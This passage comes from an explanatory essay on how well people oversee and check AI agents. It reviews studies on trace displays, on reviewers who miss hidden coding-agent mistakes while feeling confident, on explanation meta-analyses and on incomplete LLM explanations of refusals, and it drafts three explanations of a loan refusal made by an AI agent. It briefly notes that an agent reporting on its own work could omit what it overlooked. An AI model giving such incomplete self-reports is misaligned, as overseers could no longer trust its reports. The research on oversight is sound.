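People's preferences can mislead designers in the same way. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people from university classes a model's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of the texts. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, sets out a plan and then carries it out. People who read it found the step with the planted error 57% of the time and reported errors in 19% of the correct texts. With plain step-by-step text, the figures were 95% and 8%. Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 50 judgments.

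### Reading an agent's trace

Better displays help people find things in a trace. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, asked 20 people who had used coding agents ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They saw an ordinary text log for half the questions and a diagram of the agent's steps, designed by the researchers, for the other half. They answered 95% correctly with the diagram, compared with 76% with the log, and took less than half as long. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 80% to 93%, among eight people who used its own display instead of the agent's standard one.

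In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) set participants the harder task of judging whether an agent that searches the web had answered a question correctly. One question in their earlier tests was how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the final study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers using either the usual trace or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence.

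Accuracy rose from 73% with the usual trace to 77% with the new display, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48. People also found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the usual trace. The new display marked requirements with green ticks based on what the agent had reported, so a tick could be wrong.

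These results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Yan and colleagues asked about things in the trace, such as which step had failed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the answer was true, which can depend on a web page the agent never opened. In an earlier study, their participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The loan agent's process also looks reasonable, so a good diagram might make an officer more confident in a wrong refusal, even though it would quickly show that the agent had used the figure of 1,350.

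People also overestimate how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the mistake and about 6 on the others.

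An obvious failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a task without mistakes came in between. These numbers are small, and the study didn't test explanations. Still, a loan officer will normally see long runs of correct refusals before a wrong one. Developers seem to work under similar conditions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

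### Why the studies disagree

How much explanations seem to help depends on what they are compared with. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about choosing between fixed options. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone, but only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

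A review of AI for medical images, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, is more positive. It reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. In one study, doctors' accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with help from an AI system that included explanations. That comparison can't show whether the gain came from the explanations or from the AI's advice. Doctors also know a lot about the cases, so they may be better than most people at noticing when an explanation makes no sense.

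Feedback may matter as well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 74 studies and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations didn't change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of these studies told participants the correct answers as they worked.

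When people got explanations but no feedback, the team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than its better member. When they got both, it did 0.30 better, although the range of plausible values (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No study had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. But it makes sense, because people who never learn when the system was wrong can't learn which explanations to doubt. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first programs had done, though practice could account for some of the improvement.

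Loan officers get little feedback of this kind on their refusals, but they could at least learn which ones the lender later reversed because a record was wrong.

Explanations can also help people decide when to use a system. In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. Those who were first given an explanation of the system's general logic became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. Measuring only how often people accepted the system's advice would not show this benefit.

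Nearly all of these participants were judging an answer or using a tool. Few researchers seem to have tested explanations on people facing a real decision about themselves. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) comes closer than most because its participants played loan applicants. They paid 50 coins to apply and could first try to improve their credit score. They learned whether the AI had approved them, but not why. Someone who has lost coins in a game also has much less reason to study a rejection letter, or to complain about it, than someone who needed the loan to repair a car.

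### Choosing what to tell people

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists know about how people explain things to each other. Three of his findings have strongly influenced research on explaining AI:

- People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. A good answer addresses the outcome they expected.
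- They want one or two causes chosen from many, often the unusual ones.
- Explaining is social, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows and wants to know.

The applicant expected an approval, so the letter should explain why the application was refused rather than approved. It can leave out that the applicant is an adult and filled in the form correctly, although the agent would not have considered the ratio unless both were true.

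Miller's review describes explanations that people find natural, but these may not be the ones that improve their decisions. In Winikoff's tests, even short contrastive explanations didn't clearly produce more trust than no explanation. Haag found no significant difference in performance among three common types of explanation, including counterfactual ones, which are contrastive.

An explanation that gives too few causes can also do harm. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high but left out the home. If the family had brought its assets below the limit and applied again, it would have been refused again.

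Arunkumar V checked 141,750 explanations by 20 language models against seven sets of rules, including ones for food assistance and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, fixing one of them almost never led to an approval. When there were several reasons, acting on those the model cited could reverse the decision in 23% of cases for the weakest model and 99% for the strongest. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped most of the models that had room to improve. No people took part, so the results show which explanations could work but not whether anyone would follow them.

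This limits Miller's advice to select. A lender can leave out background conditions, but it has to include every ground that would be enough for a refusal on its own. If its policy also excluded people whose job contract ends within six months, an applicant with such a contract who was told only about the bureau's record could correct it, apply again and be refused again.

### Three explanations of one refusal

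The lender could use these findings to write a different explanation for each reader. The texts below and the separate debts in them are invented, and the lender would still have to test the texts on real readers. They apply only if the lender has checked for other grounds and found none.

The applicant's letter could read:

> We have refused your loan because your recorded debt payments are above our limit. You told us you earn 3,000 a month. The credit bureau reports that you pay 1,350 a month: 600 on a student loan, 450 on a car loan and 300 on a personal loan. That is 45% of your income. Our limit is 40%, so payments of 1,200 or less would have met it. We had no other reason to refuse. The bureau's entry for the personal loan is five months old. If you have repaid that loan, or if anything else here is wrong, you can reply to this letter with a bank statement, and a loan officer who has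 not worked on your application will decide again. An AI system collected these figures and drafted this decision, and a loan officer approved it.

The applicant can use the list of debts to contest the refusal. If the debts are real, the figure of 1,200 gives the applicant recourse. The applicant doesn't need the agent's written reasoning or the language model's name for either purpose.

The loan officer needs an explanation before the letter goes out, while it is still easy to change the decision:

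> The draft decision is to refuse the application, because recorded payments are 45% of income and the limit is 40%. The bureau lists three debts with payments of 1,350 in total (link to the record). However, the entry for the personal loan is five months old, and without it the ratio is 35%, which meets the limit. The first check is to ask the applicant whether the personal loan is still running.

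This version gives both sides and links to the source, as the experiments with language models suggest it should. It also reduces the officer's work to one phone call. Ordinary code should produce the "against" line by looking for old entries and recalculating the ratio without them. If the agent wrote that line, it could leave out whatever it had overlooked. The officer can open the full trace, but it isn't shown first, because a tidy series of steps could be falsely reassuring.

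The auditor arrives months later and has to judge the lender's process as well as this decision:

The agent refused the loan under the lending policy of 3 March, which sets a limit of 40%, and the fingerprint in the log matches the approved version of the agent. The evidence is the bureau's record as the agent received it, with the time of the query. The personal loan entry caused the refusal, since the agent refused in 92 of 100 reruns with the entry and in 8 of 100 without it. The loan officer approved the refusal after 20 seconds and did not open the bureau's record. Of the 1,150 refusals under this policy, 46 depended on an entry more than two months old. The head of consumer lending, who approved the use of bureau records without a check on their age, is responsible.

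Each line should link to the logs behind it, because an auditor can't check the lender's summary without them. The applicant could correct their own refusal with the letter alone, but finding the other 45 people would require the auditor's version.
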